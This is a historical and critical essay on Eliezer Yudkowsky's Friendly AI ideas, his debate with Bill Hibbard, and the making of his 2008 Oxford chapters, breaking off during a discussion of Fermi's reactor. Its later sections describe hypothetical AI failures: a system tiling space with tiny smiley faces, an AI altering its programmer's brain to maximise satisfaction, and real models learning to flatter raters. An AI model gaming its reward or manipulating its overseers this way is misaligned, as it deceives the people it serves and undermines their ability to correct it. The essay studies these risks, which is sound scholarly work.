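Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, criticized the policy in May 2003 in "Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI", which also covered the longer book. He quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable, and his hope that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, those most likely to handle the problem. Hibbard thought this put far too much trust in individuals. He expected companies and governments to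 own the most powerful AIs and give them the goals of profit and power. He thought only a broad public movement, acting through elected governments, could make them protect everybody.

Hibbard's other main objection was that the institute had left its most important terms vague. It wanted an AI to accept "valid" changes to its goals and follow its programmers' intentions, but had no strict standard for either. The full definition of Friendliness also required an AI to know human minds in great detail, which it could do only after becoming superintelligent. Until then, its programmers would have to decide what it learned, and the institutions that employed them could take advantage of the vagueness.

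Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that AIs should instead learn to value human happiness, which they would recognize from people's faces, voices and body language. In 2004 Yudkowsky replied to this kind of proposal, without naming Hibbard in the passage, by warning that an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He returned to the argument in an August 2008 blog post, "Magical Categories", and quoted Hibbard's answer that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do and would not confuse them with tiny pictures.

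Hibbard was probably right about what such an AI could recognize, but that doesn't determine which goal it would learn. Photographs of smiling people fit both the goal "make people happy" and the goal "produce this pattern of shapes". An AI that had learned the second goal could recognize that the tiny faces were not people and make them anyway. This is a strong reply to Hibbard's alternative, but it doesn't answer his political criticism, because even a perfect method for giving an AI good goals is no use if its owners prefer other goals.

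### "Coherent Extrapolated Volition"

In 2001 Yudkowsky had only a provisional account of what a Friendly AI should do, which he called "volition-based Friendliness". The AI would try to fulfil people's requests and prevent involuntary pain, death and other harm. In the most extreme version, the "Sysop Scenario", a superintelligence would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. Killing somebody without their permission would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics, but people would otherwise be free.

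Yudkowsky replaced this account in an essay of May 2004. (The typeset copy has the same misleading San Francisco imprint as the book.) He began with the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A fulfils his request but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

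He then extended the idea from Fred to everyone. He wrote that our coherent extrapolated volition is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had developed further together. An AI would predict what people would want under those conditions and act where their wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky named three of the ways such predictions can go wrong. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are. "Muddle" is how much they contradict each other, as when somebody would reject a banana if offered one and complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. If spread and muddle were too great, a young AI should leave the problem open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

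The AI would consider how strong and clear people's wishes were, as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our far more advanced selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

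This fills a gap in the 2001 design. External reference semantics needed something outside the AI for its goals to be right or wrong about, and the wishes people would have if they knew more could be that thing. But before an AI can work out these wishes, somebody must decide how much to change a person in the prediction, what counts as a better person, and how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Different choices could produce different results. Yudkowsky warned that he could give the same name to a process that replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted its waving leaves. He called his three measures "ad hoc". People's wishes might also continue to conflict however much they learned, leaving the AI little to act on.

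Yudkowsky didn't regard the essay as a solution to AI safety. He thought arguing about what an AI should do was easy and distracting, because nobody could yet make an AI do it. He saw the hard part as designing a goal system that wouldn't automatically wipe out humanity. This was a large change from 2001, when he had expected Friendliness to take little effort compared with AI itself.

### What he took back

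Yudkowsky described these changes in September 2008 in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson. In "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" he wrote that he had started working on Friendly AI only as a precaution, in case there was no right morality for a superintelligence to find. In "Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth" he criticized himself for adjusting his beliefs a little at a time without admitting that his original plan was wrong.

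According to "My Naturalistic Awakening", the decisive change came when Yudkowsky began to think of intelligence as an optimization process, which is anything that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. More power makes such a process better at reaching the outcomes it steers towards, but doesn't make those outcomes better. He said he wasn't sure what year this change happened. In "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", he concluded that he could have destroyed the world, despite his good intentions, if he had been able to carry out his early plans.

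He wrote these posts years after the events, but the older texts support their main outline. In 2001 Yudkowsky already thought that an AI would be Friendly only if its programmers built it that way. Yet he still wanted it to "seek out the true philosophy of Friendliness", which suggests that he had not completely given up on the idea of an existing morality that a clever enough mind could discover. As he later said, he abandoned that idea gradually.

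| Question | 1996 to 1998 | 2001 | 2004 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where would an AI get the right goals? | It would discover them | From its programmers, whose mistakes it would correct | From what people would want if they knew more and thought longer |
| How hard is it to make a powerful AI safe? | Intelligence should be enough | Easy compared with building the AI | Harder than building an AI that kills everyone |
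| What do faster computers do? | Bring the Singularity closer | Help careless teams more than careful ones | Make it easier to wipe out humanity |

Yudkowsky kept more of his earlier views than the table suggests. He still expected an AI to redesign itself and become vastly more intelligent than people, thought it was a mistake to expect it to have human motives, and rejected fixed lists of rules. He also still wanted his own side to build the first superintelligence. In 2004 he hoped to find the money and people, solve the technical problems, and finish before anyone else built an AI that could improve itself but was not designed to be Friendly.

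Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying had changed, however. In 2000 he had wanted a superhuman AI as protection against nanotechnology, but by 2004 he thought that an AI without a solution to Friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity, so the urgent task was now safety research. In 1996 he had used the doubling of computer speeds to show how soon the Singularity could come, but by 2004 he saw the same trend as a danger. More computing power made his rivals more dangerous because it reduced the skill needed to wipe out the human species, and it did not help make an AI Friendly.

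## How two chapters came to be published by Oxford University Press, 2002 to 2008

Springer was the first academic publisher to print Yudkowsky's work on AI, a paper called "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" that he wrote while he was still in Atlanta. A draft was announced on SL4 on 7 April 2002, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He argued that general intelligence has no single secret and depends on five layers, each built on the one below: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Somebody who saves a cup from falling off a table sees it with the senses, recognizes it with the concepts "cup" and "falling", combines these in the thought that the cup is about to fall, and deliberates, however briefly, about catching it.

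The paper appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a volume edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin and dated 2007. This was about five years after the draft and a year before the Oxford book. Goertzel had endorsed Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" in 2001. The paper was mainly about how intelligence works, and a volume of AI research was unlikely to reach many people who studied disasters. The two Oxford chapters, by contrast, were written for a book about disasters of every kind.

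### The move to California and Peter Thiel's money

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005, eleven months after announcing Tyler Emerson as its executive director. The timeline describes the move as a strategic decision to be near technology companies and research institutions, but cites no one who took part in the decision. The explanation is plausible, since Yudkowsky had written in 2000 that his movement needed rich supporters in Silicon Valley, but it may be a guess based on what happened next.

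On 20 December 2005 the institute began a fundraising campaign in which Thiel matched donations up to a total of $100,000. The campaign ended on 19 February 2006 and was successful, according to the timeline. If donors used the whole offer, it raised $200,000. Thiel's half alone would have paid Yudkowsky's 2002 salary of $24,000 for more than four years.

The campaign overlapped with Yudkowsky's work on the Oxford chapters. The timeline lists his contributions under 2005, and he dated one of his remarks about the existing literature to January 2006, while Thiel's offer was open. Silicon Valley money was therefore reaching his employer while he was writing. But he had already reached the chapter's most important conclusion in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" in May 2004, nine months before the institute's move and nineteen months before Thiel's campaign. He thought it was harder to make a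 powerful AI safe than to build one that would wipe out humanity.

### How the editors put the book together

Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) wrote that they conceived *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2004, when Ćirković was visiting Oxford. Ćirković, an astrophysicist at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade who also taught at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia, thanked an Oxford hospitality scheme and the Open Society Foundation of Belgrade for the visit. The editors began planning the book before Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and before Yudkowsky's institute moved to California.

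They defined a global catastrophic risk loosely, as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They counted an event that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, but not one that killed 10,000 or cost $10 billion, and they left the boundary in between vague. They were especially concerned with existential risks, which threaten to end intelligent life that began on Earth or to ruin its prospects permanently. They wrote that they wanted to encourage more serious study of existential risks, but thought it better to begin with a broad foundation.

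This choice made room for a chapter on AI beside chapters on volcanoes and asteroids. The editors admitted that nobody could estimate some risks rigorously from data, and that studies of them had to rely on plausibility arguments, analogies and personal judgement. They thought leaving such risks out would be "misplaced scientism", because some of the largest risks might be among them. Lack of data is a poor reason to assume that a danger is small, but it makes a chapter harder to check. Readers who doubt a claim about superhuman AI can examine only the argument, without anything like the crater counts they could use to check an estimate of asteroid strikes.

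Bostrom and Ćirković placed AI in the part of the book on unintended consequences, with climate change, pandemics, physics experiments and social collapse. They put nanotechnology in the part on hostile acts. They called the division "fairly arbitrary", but AI's placement matched Yudkowsky's view that the main danger was a mistake by well-meaning people.

The editors chose the contributors and told them to consider how each risk might change over time. They did not explain how they chose them, and wrote only that "many contingencies beyond the editors' control" had affected the contents. Many contributors were leading specialists. Frank Wilczek, who wrote about particle accelerators, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2004. Edwin Kilbourne, who covered pandemics, had developed influenza vaccines, and Richard Posner, who covered public policy, was a federal judge in Chicago.

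Other contributors came from circles where people already knew Yudkowsky. Robin Hanson, by then an economist at George Mason University, wrote the chapter on social collapse. James Hughes, who wrote about apocalyptic beliefs, was executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, whose conferences the Singularity Institute had sponsored in 2004 and 2005. The editors also thanked "Michael Vasser" for useful discussions. This was almost certainly Michael Vassar, who became the Singularity Institute's president in 2009.

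Bostrom had known Yudkowsky's ideas since at least September 1998, when both took part in Hanson's discussion of Vinge and Bostrom used the park-bench example. That is their earliest known contact, though they may have corresponded before then. Bostrom was also interested in the subject himself, and *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed machine intelligence among the technologies that offered unprecedented opportunities and risks. He probably invited Yudkowsky because he wanted a chapter on AI and knew very few people who had worked on its dangers.

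Yudkowsky wrote two of the book's twenty-two chapters. Ćirković, who co-wrote the introduction, was the only other author with more than one. The AI chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), is 38 pages long (pp. 308–345). That is well above the average of about 24, though the editors warned readers not to take a chapter's length as a measure of how serious they thought the risk was. "Creating Friendly AI" is far longer, at 278 pages. Yudkowsky, who had never had a length limit on his own website, wrote that he had done his best to support his conclusions "in limited space".

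### Reviewing a chapter and reviewing a journal article

An academic journal usually judges a finished article. The editor sends it to two or more specialists, who are usually anonymous and may recommend rejection. The author then has to answer their objections or give up. Most journals reject many of the articles they receive, so acceptance shows that at least a few qualified strangers thought the work good enough to print.

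Most of the selection for an edited volume happens before the chapters are written, when the editors choose a theme, find a publisher and invite contributors. A university press normally asks outside scholars to assess the proposal or the manuscript, but their opinion of the whole book may reveal little about a particular chapter. The editors read the chapters and may send them to referees. They can reject a chapter, but they have reasons not to, because they invited its author and would have a gap to fill.

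This system helped Yudkowsky. If he had sent his chapter to a journal in 2006, the editor would have had to decide whether the subject belonged there, and then find referees for a field that hardly existed. An AI researcher might have thought the chapter too speculative, and a philosopher might have thought it too technical. Bostrom and Ćirković had already decided that the subject belonged in their book, so Yudkowsky did not have to persuade sceptical strangers that superhuman AI was worth discussing.

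The editors, Bostrom and Ćirković, wrote that Cosma Shalizi, whom they called a "physicist and polymath", had read a draft of the entire book closely and critically. They also thanked three people at Oxford University Press for guiding the project. They did not mention referees for individual chapters, though editors often leave anonymous referees out of their thanks.

The publicity page for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* includes *Nature*'s description of the book as "a mine of peer-reviewed information". This could mean that referees reviewed every chapter, that the press sent the whole manuscript to outside scholars, or only that the contributors relied on peer-reviewed research. It is weak evidence that an AI specialist assessed Yudkowsky's argument before publication.

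### The draft of August 2006

The draft is better evidence of who read the AI chapter. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) is dated 31 August 2006 and gives his address as the Singularity Institute in Palo Alto, California. In the first footnote, Yudkowsky thanked thirteen people for their comments: the book's two editors, Hanson, Goertzel, Bill Hibbard, Eric Baum, Michael Roy Ames, Keith Henson, John K Clark, Peter McCluskey, Emil Gilliam, Michael Wilson and Olie Lamb.

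At least two of the readers named in the footnote, Hanson and Bostrom, had taken part in the 1998 discussion connected with the Extropians list. More of them were probably list members, because Yudkowsky had found most of his earlier critics on mailing lists. He didn't give the readers' affiliations or explain why he chose them, so it is unclear from the footnote how many were regulars on the Extropians list or SL4.

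Hanson, Bostrom and Hibbard had all publicly criticized Yudkowsky's earlier ideas, so he had shown the chapter to people who were able and willing to find faults in it. Unlike with journal referees, he could ignore their advice unless it came from the two editors.

Yudkowsky had compared one of Hibbard's proposals to a story about a neural network that was supposed to recognize tanks but learned the wrong thing. After seeing an earlier version of the draft, Hibbard wrote a reply arguing that the comparison did not apply to reinforcement learning in general, in which an AI learns from rewards. Yudkowsky kept the comparison but added a footnote that mentioned Hibbard's reply and where to find it.

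Yudkowsky (2006) also wrote that "there are no existing major works to cite (as of January 2006)", referring to technical literature on AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe. The claim is reasonable if "major" means a long academic study devoted to that subject. Bostrom's 2002 paper covered many kinds of threat, and Yudkowsky's own 2001 book had not gone through a journal or an academic press. But the claim could give a newcomer the impression that he had nobody to build on. Good, Vinge and Hibbard had all published relevant work by then, and Yudkowsky cited Vinge's paper and quoted Hibbard's proposal in the draft.

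He was probably well into the chapter by January 2006, the date given in that sentence, because a writer still planning it would have had little reason to record the state of the literature. The biography at the back of the printed book describes his research "as of 2006", which suggests that he supplied the biography at about the same time. It mentions "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", "Creating Friendly AI" and some informal essays on rationality, but not "Staring into the Singularity".

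### The companion chapter on biases

Yudkowsky's other chapter, "Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks", is about the systematic errors people make when they think about disasters. It continued work he had begun outside AI. In 2003 he published an introduction to Bayesian reasoning, the method of changing one's confidence as evidence arrives. That April he told SL4 that he planned to write a book on rationality, which he hoped would attract talented people to the institute.

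The chapter reviews findings by psychologists and economists and applies them to very large risks. It discusses the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a detailed story is more probable than the same story with fewer details. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a pandemic will kill 10 million people this century, and a 20 per cent chance that any such pandemic would start in a laboratory. The chance of a laboratory pandemic on that scale is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 per cent. Yet a vivid account of an escaped virus may frighten readers more, and seem more likely to them, than the bare prediction of a pandemic.

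Yudkowsky also covered scope neglect, in which people's concern hardly grows with the number of lives at stake, and bystander apathy, in which people are less likely to act when others are present. The editors quoted his observation that the possible extinction of humanity seems to trigger "a different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child, he wrote, may respond to such a risk by saying that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

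Yudkowsky opened the chapter on cognitive biases by pointing out that few people would choose to destroy the world, which makes it worrying that somebody might do so by mistake. The chapter prepared readers for his argument about AI, and in the AI chapter he strongly recommended reading it first. He thought the research on cognitive biases was "settled science", so a writer could simply quote the literature, but that AI was not. Because biases tend to have more effect when information is scarce, he concluded that people needed to be especially careful when thinking about AI.

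This is good advice, but readers can't tell which side of a dispute is biased just by knowing about biases. It would be a mistake for a sceptic to dismiss AI risk because nothing like it has ever happened, or for a believer to accept it because a detailed story makes it easy to imagine. Hanson or Hibbard could have used the same chapter to question Yudkowsky's forecasts.

### Where the AI chapter came from

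| Question | Answer | How certain is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the author live? | In the San Francisco Bay Area | Very likely |
| Where did he publish it? | With Oxford University Press, and free on his own website | Certain |
| Who read it? | Thirteen people who commented on the draft, then researchers on risk and AI | Certain for those named in reviews, citations and thanks |
| Who paid? | The Singularity Institute, whose donors included Thiel | Very likely |
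| Whom was it meant for? | Academics, business people, policy analysts, activists and curious members of the public | Certain for the book as a whole |
| Who reviewed or edited it? | Bostrom, Ćirković, Shalizi and Yudkowsky's other named readers | Certain, though there may also have been anonymous referees |

The Palo Alto address was the institute's, and Yudkowsky could have written the chapter at home or while visiting somewhere else. The DT Next profile, which says he moved to the Bay Area in 2005, is better evidence. Together, the address and the profile make it very likely that he wrote the chapter there.

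"Creating Friendly AI" has San Francisco on its front page, but Yudkowsky wrote it in or near Atlanta. Oxford University Press published the AI chapter, but he wrote it after the institute had moved to California. The book's editors were based in Oxford and Belgrade, a company in Chennai, India, set the type, and a printer in Chippenham, England, produced the paperback.

Critics who connect these ideas with Silicon Valley have a stronger case with this chapter than with either earlier text, since Yudkowsky, his employer and one of its best-known donors, Thiel, were all in the Bay Area. But there is no sign that Thiel influenced the chapter, and he is not among the thirteen people Yudkowsky thanked. Bostrom and Ćirković, who worked in Europe, had the clearest power over what went into the book.

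Yudkowsky had potential donors in mind. In the draft he warned that people who underestimated the power of intelligence would also underestimate AI, and he feared that the few researchers, grant-making foundations and individual philanthropists concerned with humanity's survival might therefore ignore it. His employer would benefit if he persuaded them. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it applies to many of the book's other contributors too, since specialists in asteroids or pandemics also benefit when people take their subject seriously.

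Yudkowsky also kept part of his old way of publishing by putting the draft on his website, under a licence that let anyone copy and distribute it if they credited him and left the text unaltered (Yudkowsky 2007). A Russian website reposted it in English, and his institute's site carried a Korean translation. The hardback cost £25, so many people who know the chapter have probably read only the free version. They would have missed the book's other chapters and any changes he and the editors made before it was printed.

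### How people received the book

Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks* on 3 July 2008. From 17 to 20 July, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute held a conference with the same title in Oxford and informally surveyed participants about their views on the risks. Times Higher Education's *University of Oxford* (2008) reported on the conference and quoted Bostrom, who wanted people to understand such dangers and take the most cost-effective steps against them. By then the institute described the subject on its *Global Catastrophic Risks* site as one of its four research programmes.

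Martin Rees, the astronomer who had placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe", wrote the foreword. He called the book "fascinating and provocative" and recommended it to scientists, policy-makers and ethicists. His own worries were mainly about climate change, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and he mentioned AI only briefly, repeating Good's idea that a superintelligent machine might be the last invention people need to make. But he thought readers should keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas that seemed close to science fiction.

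Seth Baum's *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009), published in *Risk Analysis*, was very favourable. Baum, then at Pennsylvania State University, called the book "an invaluable resource for anyone working on the topic". He valued its attempt to bring separate research communities together, because only comparing many risks could show which were most urgent. He also noticed that specialists disagreed about basic questions, such as whether physicists should run experiments that some people considered dangerous.

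Baum also criticised several chapters for missing references and wrote, without naming any, that some were "clearly more authoritative than others". He regretted that the book had no chapters on biodiversity loss or on methods for collecting and comparing expert opinion. Such methods would have been particularly useful for AI, where experts' judgements had to take the place of data.

The reviewer was "particularly glad" that the editors had included AI and nanotechnology, which he called "exotic" risks without strong institutional support for research. He summarized Yudkowsky's AI chapter in one sentence, saying that AI was very hard to assess but might eventually destroy humanity or, if it was Friendly, protect people from all the other risks. He thought it was dangerous to ignore such technologies, but he did not examine the reasoning. He was also sympathetic to the book and strongly agreed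 with what he took to be its basic message, "that nothing is more important today". His review is therefore not an independent test of Yudkowsky's argument, though it shows that his concern could now appear in a journal on risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

A later notice, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015), dates the paperback to 2011, though the paperback's copyright page gives only 2008. At least one detail in the paperback seems newer than the hardback. The editors' acknowledgements refer to the Oxford Martin School, which the institute's website had earlier called the James Martin 21st Century School.

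## What the 2008 chapter argued

In the free draft, Yudkowsky opened the AI chapter by saying that the greatest danger of AI is "that people conclude too early that they understand it". He thought the field had a poor reputation because AI researchers had made large promises and failed to keep them, not merely because AI was hard. Astronomers can't build a star from hydrogen, but nobody laughs at them for it, because they never promised to. The researchers' failed promises suggested to him that people very easily believe they know more about AI than they do.

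His companion chapter warned that someone might destroy the world by mistake. Much of the AI chapter is about how that could happen because people are confidently wrong about what a powerful AI would do.

### Why people expect an AI to be like them

Yudkowsky began by arguing that evolution gives practically every member of a species the same complex machinery. Two robins may differ in how smooth their feathers are, for example, but both have wings. He reasoned from the odds of inheriting many genes together. If an organ needs ten genes to work, and half the species carries each gene independently of the others, an animal's chance of having all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Even if nine animals in ten carry each gene, only about a third have the full set. Natural selection can therefore build complex machinery only step by step. Each new gene spreads after the genes it depends on have become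 common, until practically the whole species has all of them.

He took this argument from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who applied it to the mind. People in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. People can therefore predict each other fairly well by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This worked for our ancestors because every powerful intelligence they met was human. An AI doesn't share human ancestry, so there is no reason to expect the method to work on it.

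As evidence that people use the method anyway, Yudkowsky described a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects said that God could be in several places and attend to several things at once. The subjects then heard stories in which, for example, God saved people from drowning, and answered questions about the stories or retold them. But their answers tended to put God in one place, doing one thing after another. Another group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. This group also made Uncomp too human, though significantly less so than the first group made God.

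The experiment supports a slightly different conclusion from the one Yudkowsky needed. The subjects lost track of where Uncomp could be and how much it could do at once, but the stories didn't test what they thought Uncomp wanted. Someone can imagine a computer doing one job at a time without expecting it to feel pride or resentment. Still, the subjects made mistakes about facts the experimenters had told them outright, so they could probably make mistakes about motives too, which people usually leave unstated.

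Yudkowsky took an example about motives from the covers of old science-fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and treated this as a fact about her that any creature would notice, probably without asking what an insect would find attractive. An insect that likes hard shells also has no reason to want to stop liking them, so it would not help the artist to reply that an advanced insect would realize soft skin is nicer and re-engineer itself to prefer it.

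Yudkowsky's own 1996 argument about superhuman minds and their built-in goals had a similar fault. He warned in the chapter that each step in a long chain of reasoning is another chance to introduce a human assumption without noticing.

### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky thought that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which have a good deal in common. For example, ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes fuel for cells, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. He asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, where a tiny circle contains human minds, a slightly larger circle around it contains all the minds that biology has produced, and the rest of the map contains all other possible minds.

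The wide range of possible minds doesn't show which ones people will build. The space of possible houses includes houses without doors, but architects don't choose designs at random. AI developers are also likely to use a few methods that work and to want results that people find useful. Still, the range of possible minds means that a prediction about "AIs" in general needs more support than the fact that they are intelligent. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion too, and applied it to optimists and pessimists alike. He thought the task was to choose one particular design whose good effects somebody could justify predicting, and that it was a mistake to ask whether AIs in general would attack people or cure cancer.

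He called a common mistake of this kind the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", after the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could build one the size of a city. The argument leaves out whether the superintelligence would want to. People make the same mistake when they argue against building an AI because it could wipe out humanity, or for building one because it could save millions of lives.

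Yudkowsky had called predicting smarter minds futile in 1996, but the chapter also took a more careful position on this. If you are in an unfamiliar city and a friend who knows it drives you to the airport, you can't predict a single turn, but you can predict that you will arrive, because you know what your friend is trying to do. In the same way, he thought people could predict the results of a much smarter mind's actions if they knew its goals. This removes the contradiction in his earlier view, but it makes such predictions depend on knowing the goals.

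### Designs that engineers can understand

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can tell what an arbitrary program does, not even whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Yudkowsky argued that engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably because they choose a design they can understand instead of trying to predict an arbitrary one. Similarly, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that will hold at least thirty tons, without working out what every possible heap of steel would support.

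Yudkowsky thought researchers could cause a disaster by combining techniques that worked until they had a powerful AI, without understanding how the whole system operated. They would then trust it to be friendly with no better reason than alchemists had for expecting to turn lead into gold. He added that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly as long as researchers recognize their ignorance.

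An AI that can rewrite itself poses an extra problem, because its goals might change. Yudkowsky thought that an AI would normally want to keep its goals, just as he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he didn't want people to die. But an AI might change its goals by accident, so he looked to the way engineers check chips. A chip with 155 million transistors is too complicated for people to check by hand, and the theorem-proving software of the time couldn't check one alone. Engineers instead choose the main steps of a proof, one program fills in the details, and a simpler program verifies every step. A proof with ten billion steps can then be as reliable as one with ten. He suggested that an AI might check changes to its own code in a similar way.

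The comparison helps with only part of the problem. A proof shows that a chip matches its specification, and everyone agrees on what multiplication is, but nobody has a specification for "benefits people" that a program could check. Yudkowsky presented the idea as worth studying and did not claim to have worked it out.

Yudkowsky was blunter about the methods researchers were using. He wrote that neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many connections, were opaque because users had no idea how they reached their decisions. His nightmare was that the field would develop mature, powerful and publicly available techniques that could produce AI but not Friendly AI, and that safety researchers would have to redo decades of work. The first half of this has largely come true. The leading systems of 2026 are enormous neural networks, and their makers can explain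 only some of what happens inside them. He also claimed that such networks are unsuitable for safe AI, but he asserted this more than he argued for it. He required an AI that would preserve exactly the same goals through repeated redesigns. A developer who wants a less ambitious machine that people can switch off and replace may not need that.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky wrote that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein when it should make them think of humans as a species. He compared the differences that IQ tests measure between people to millimetre differences in height among giants. He argued that charm, musical talent and business sense also come from the brain, and that chimpanzees lack the intelligence to run a company. Guns, too, are a product of intelligence, which he thought people overlook when they say that intelligence is no match for a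 gun. He thought the whole range from the village idiot to Einstein would be a small dot on a scale from an amoeba to a human.

If Yudkowsky was right, an AI could improve steadily for decades while everyone still called it stupid, then go from below the least intelligent person to above the most intelligent in about a month. He didn't expect exactly this, because he doubted that progress would be so steady, but he used the scenario to explain how AI could surprise people without any sudden change in the technology.

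The size of the human range depends on how one measures intelligence, and the chapter gives no units. The range is small if the measure is brain anatomy, but it could be large if the measure is how much extra research each step takes. The record since 2008 does not fit well with the idea that AI would cross this range quickly. Language models could write fluent paragraphs several years before they could do expert work in mathematics or programming. They have also outperformed specialists at some tasks while failing at others that children find easy, so their progress has not followed a single scale. Yudkowsky had a stronger case when he wrote that people would keep moving the goal, no longer calling an achievement AI once a machine had managed it.

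### Tanks, smiles and the argument with Hibbard

Yudkowsky divided failed attempts at Friendly AI into two overlapping kinds. In a philosophical failure, the builders choose the wrong goal, so people are worse off even though the AI does what they intended. In a technical failure, the builders misunderstand their own code, and the AI does something they didn't intend.

Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure was a programmer who builds an AI to introduce communism. Many early communists were well-meaning people who predicted, wrongly, that communism would make workers happier and richer. An AI given the goal of happiness can notice that communism isn't producing it and try something else, but an AI given the goal of communism has no reason to stop, whatever it learns about communism's effects. He said the same about libertarianism, or whatever system the reader happened to favour.

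Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a well-known story about the US Army. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified 50 more of each. But when the Pentagon tested it on other pictures, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

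Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal because he couldn't find a first-hand report, and he repeated the warning in *Magical Categories*. The story illustrates the problem well but isn't evidence of how often it happens. Its main lesson holds even if the story is untrue. A perfect score on the test photographs meant very little because they shared the fault of the training photographs.

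He then applied this lesson to Hibbard's 2001 proposal for machines that value human happiness. He repeated his warning about tiny smiley faces, this time describing a galaxy filled with molecular ones, and used the tank story to explain how this could happen. A network trained only to tell smiles from frowns might count a tiny picture of a smile as a real smile.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular kind of neural network. He argued that reinforcement learning only separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, which Yudkowsky did himself. Hibbard thought the smiley faces showed that Yudkowsky was "more concerned with dramatic effect than with truth". He also found the example inconsistent, because the Army's network was simply bad at its job, whereas the imagined AI was brilliant at everything except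 telling a smile from a drawing.

Yudkowsky replied in their correspondence that the AI would not check its code for mistakes and hand it back, because the AI was the code. A young AI couldn't make molecular faces, so nobody would have occasion to teach it that they didn't count. Once it could make them, it would be too late to correct it. Even if everyone on Earth frowned at it, trillions of tiny smiles would far outweigh a few billion frowns.

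Hibbard had already revised his plan in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would train the machine to recognize happiness, and the happiness it recognized would train its actions. People could then correct errors they could see, but this wouldn't help once the machine could control what they expressed. In the chapter, Yudkowsky described a similar danger: an AI that aimed to satisfy its programmer might alter the programmer's brain to make the programmer as satisfied as possible.

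Although Hibbard was right that one doubtful story about a simple classifier is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, a machine can, as Yudkowsky said, distinguish a person from a picture without its goals depending on the difference. AI companies have since tried something close to Hibbard's second plan, training language models partly on a learned estimate of what human raters will approve of. The models became much more useful, but they also learned to flatter people and agree with their mistakes, which raters had unintentionally rewarded. This is a mild form of the error Yudkowsky described, and the developers could still notice it and retrain the model.

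After both of them had moved on, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* took up the argument under the heading "The Smiley Tiling Berserker", straight after an objection that a similar scenario relies on a strange definition of intelligence. But such a machine would be just as dangerous to the people in its way whether or not it counts as intelligent.

### The case for a sudden jump

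Yudkowsky argued that AI could improve explosively, though many people doubted it because AI research was slow. He drew a comparison with the history of nuclear power. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from splitting atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago and produced the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

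A chain reaction dies out if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942 his team gradually pulled out the last control rod. Several times the radiation rose and levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. In the afternoon they pulled the rod out another foot, and the radiation kept rising.

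At that point k was 1.0006. The figures that Yudkowsky gives explain why nobody was hurt:

- When 100 uranium atoms split, they release 242 neutrons within about a ten-thousandth of a second.
- Another 1.58 neutrons, on average, appear about ten seconds later.
- Those few late neutrons stretch the average generation to roughly a tenth of a second, so about 1,200 generations pass in two minutes.
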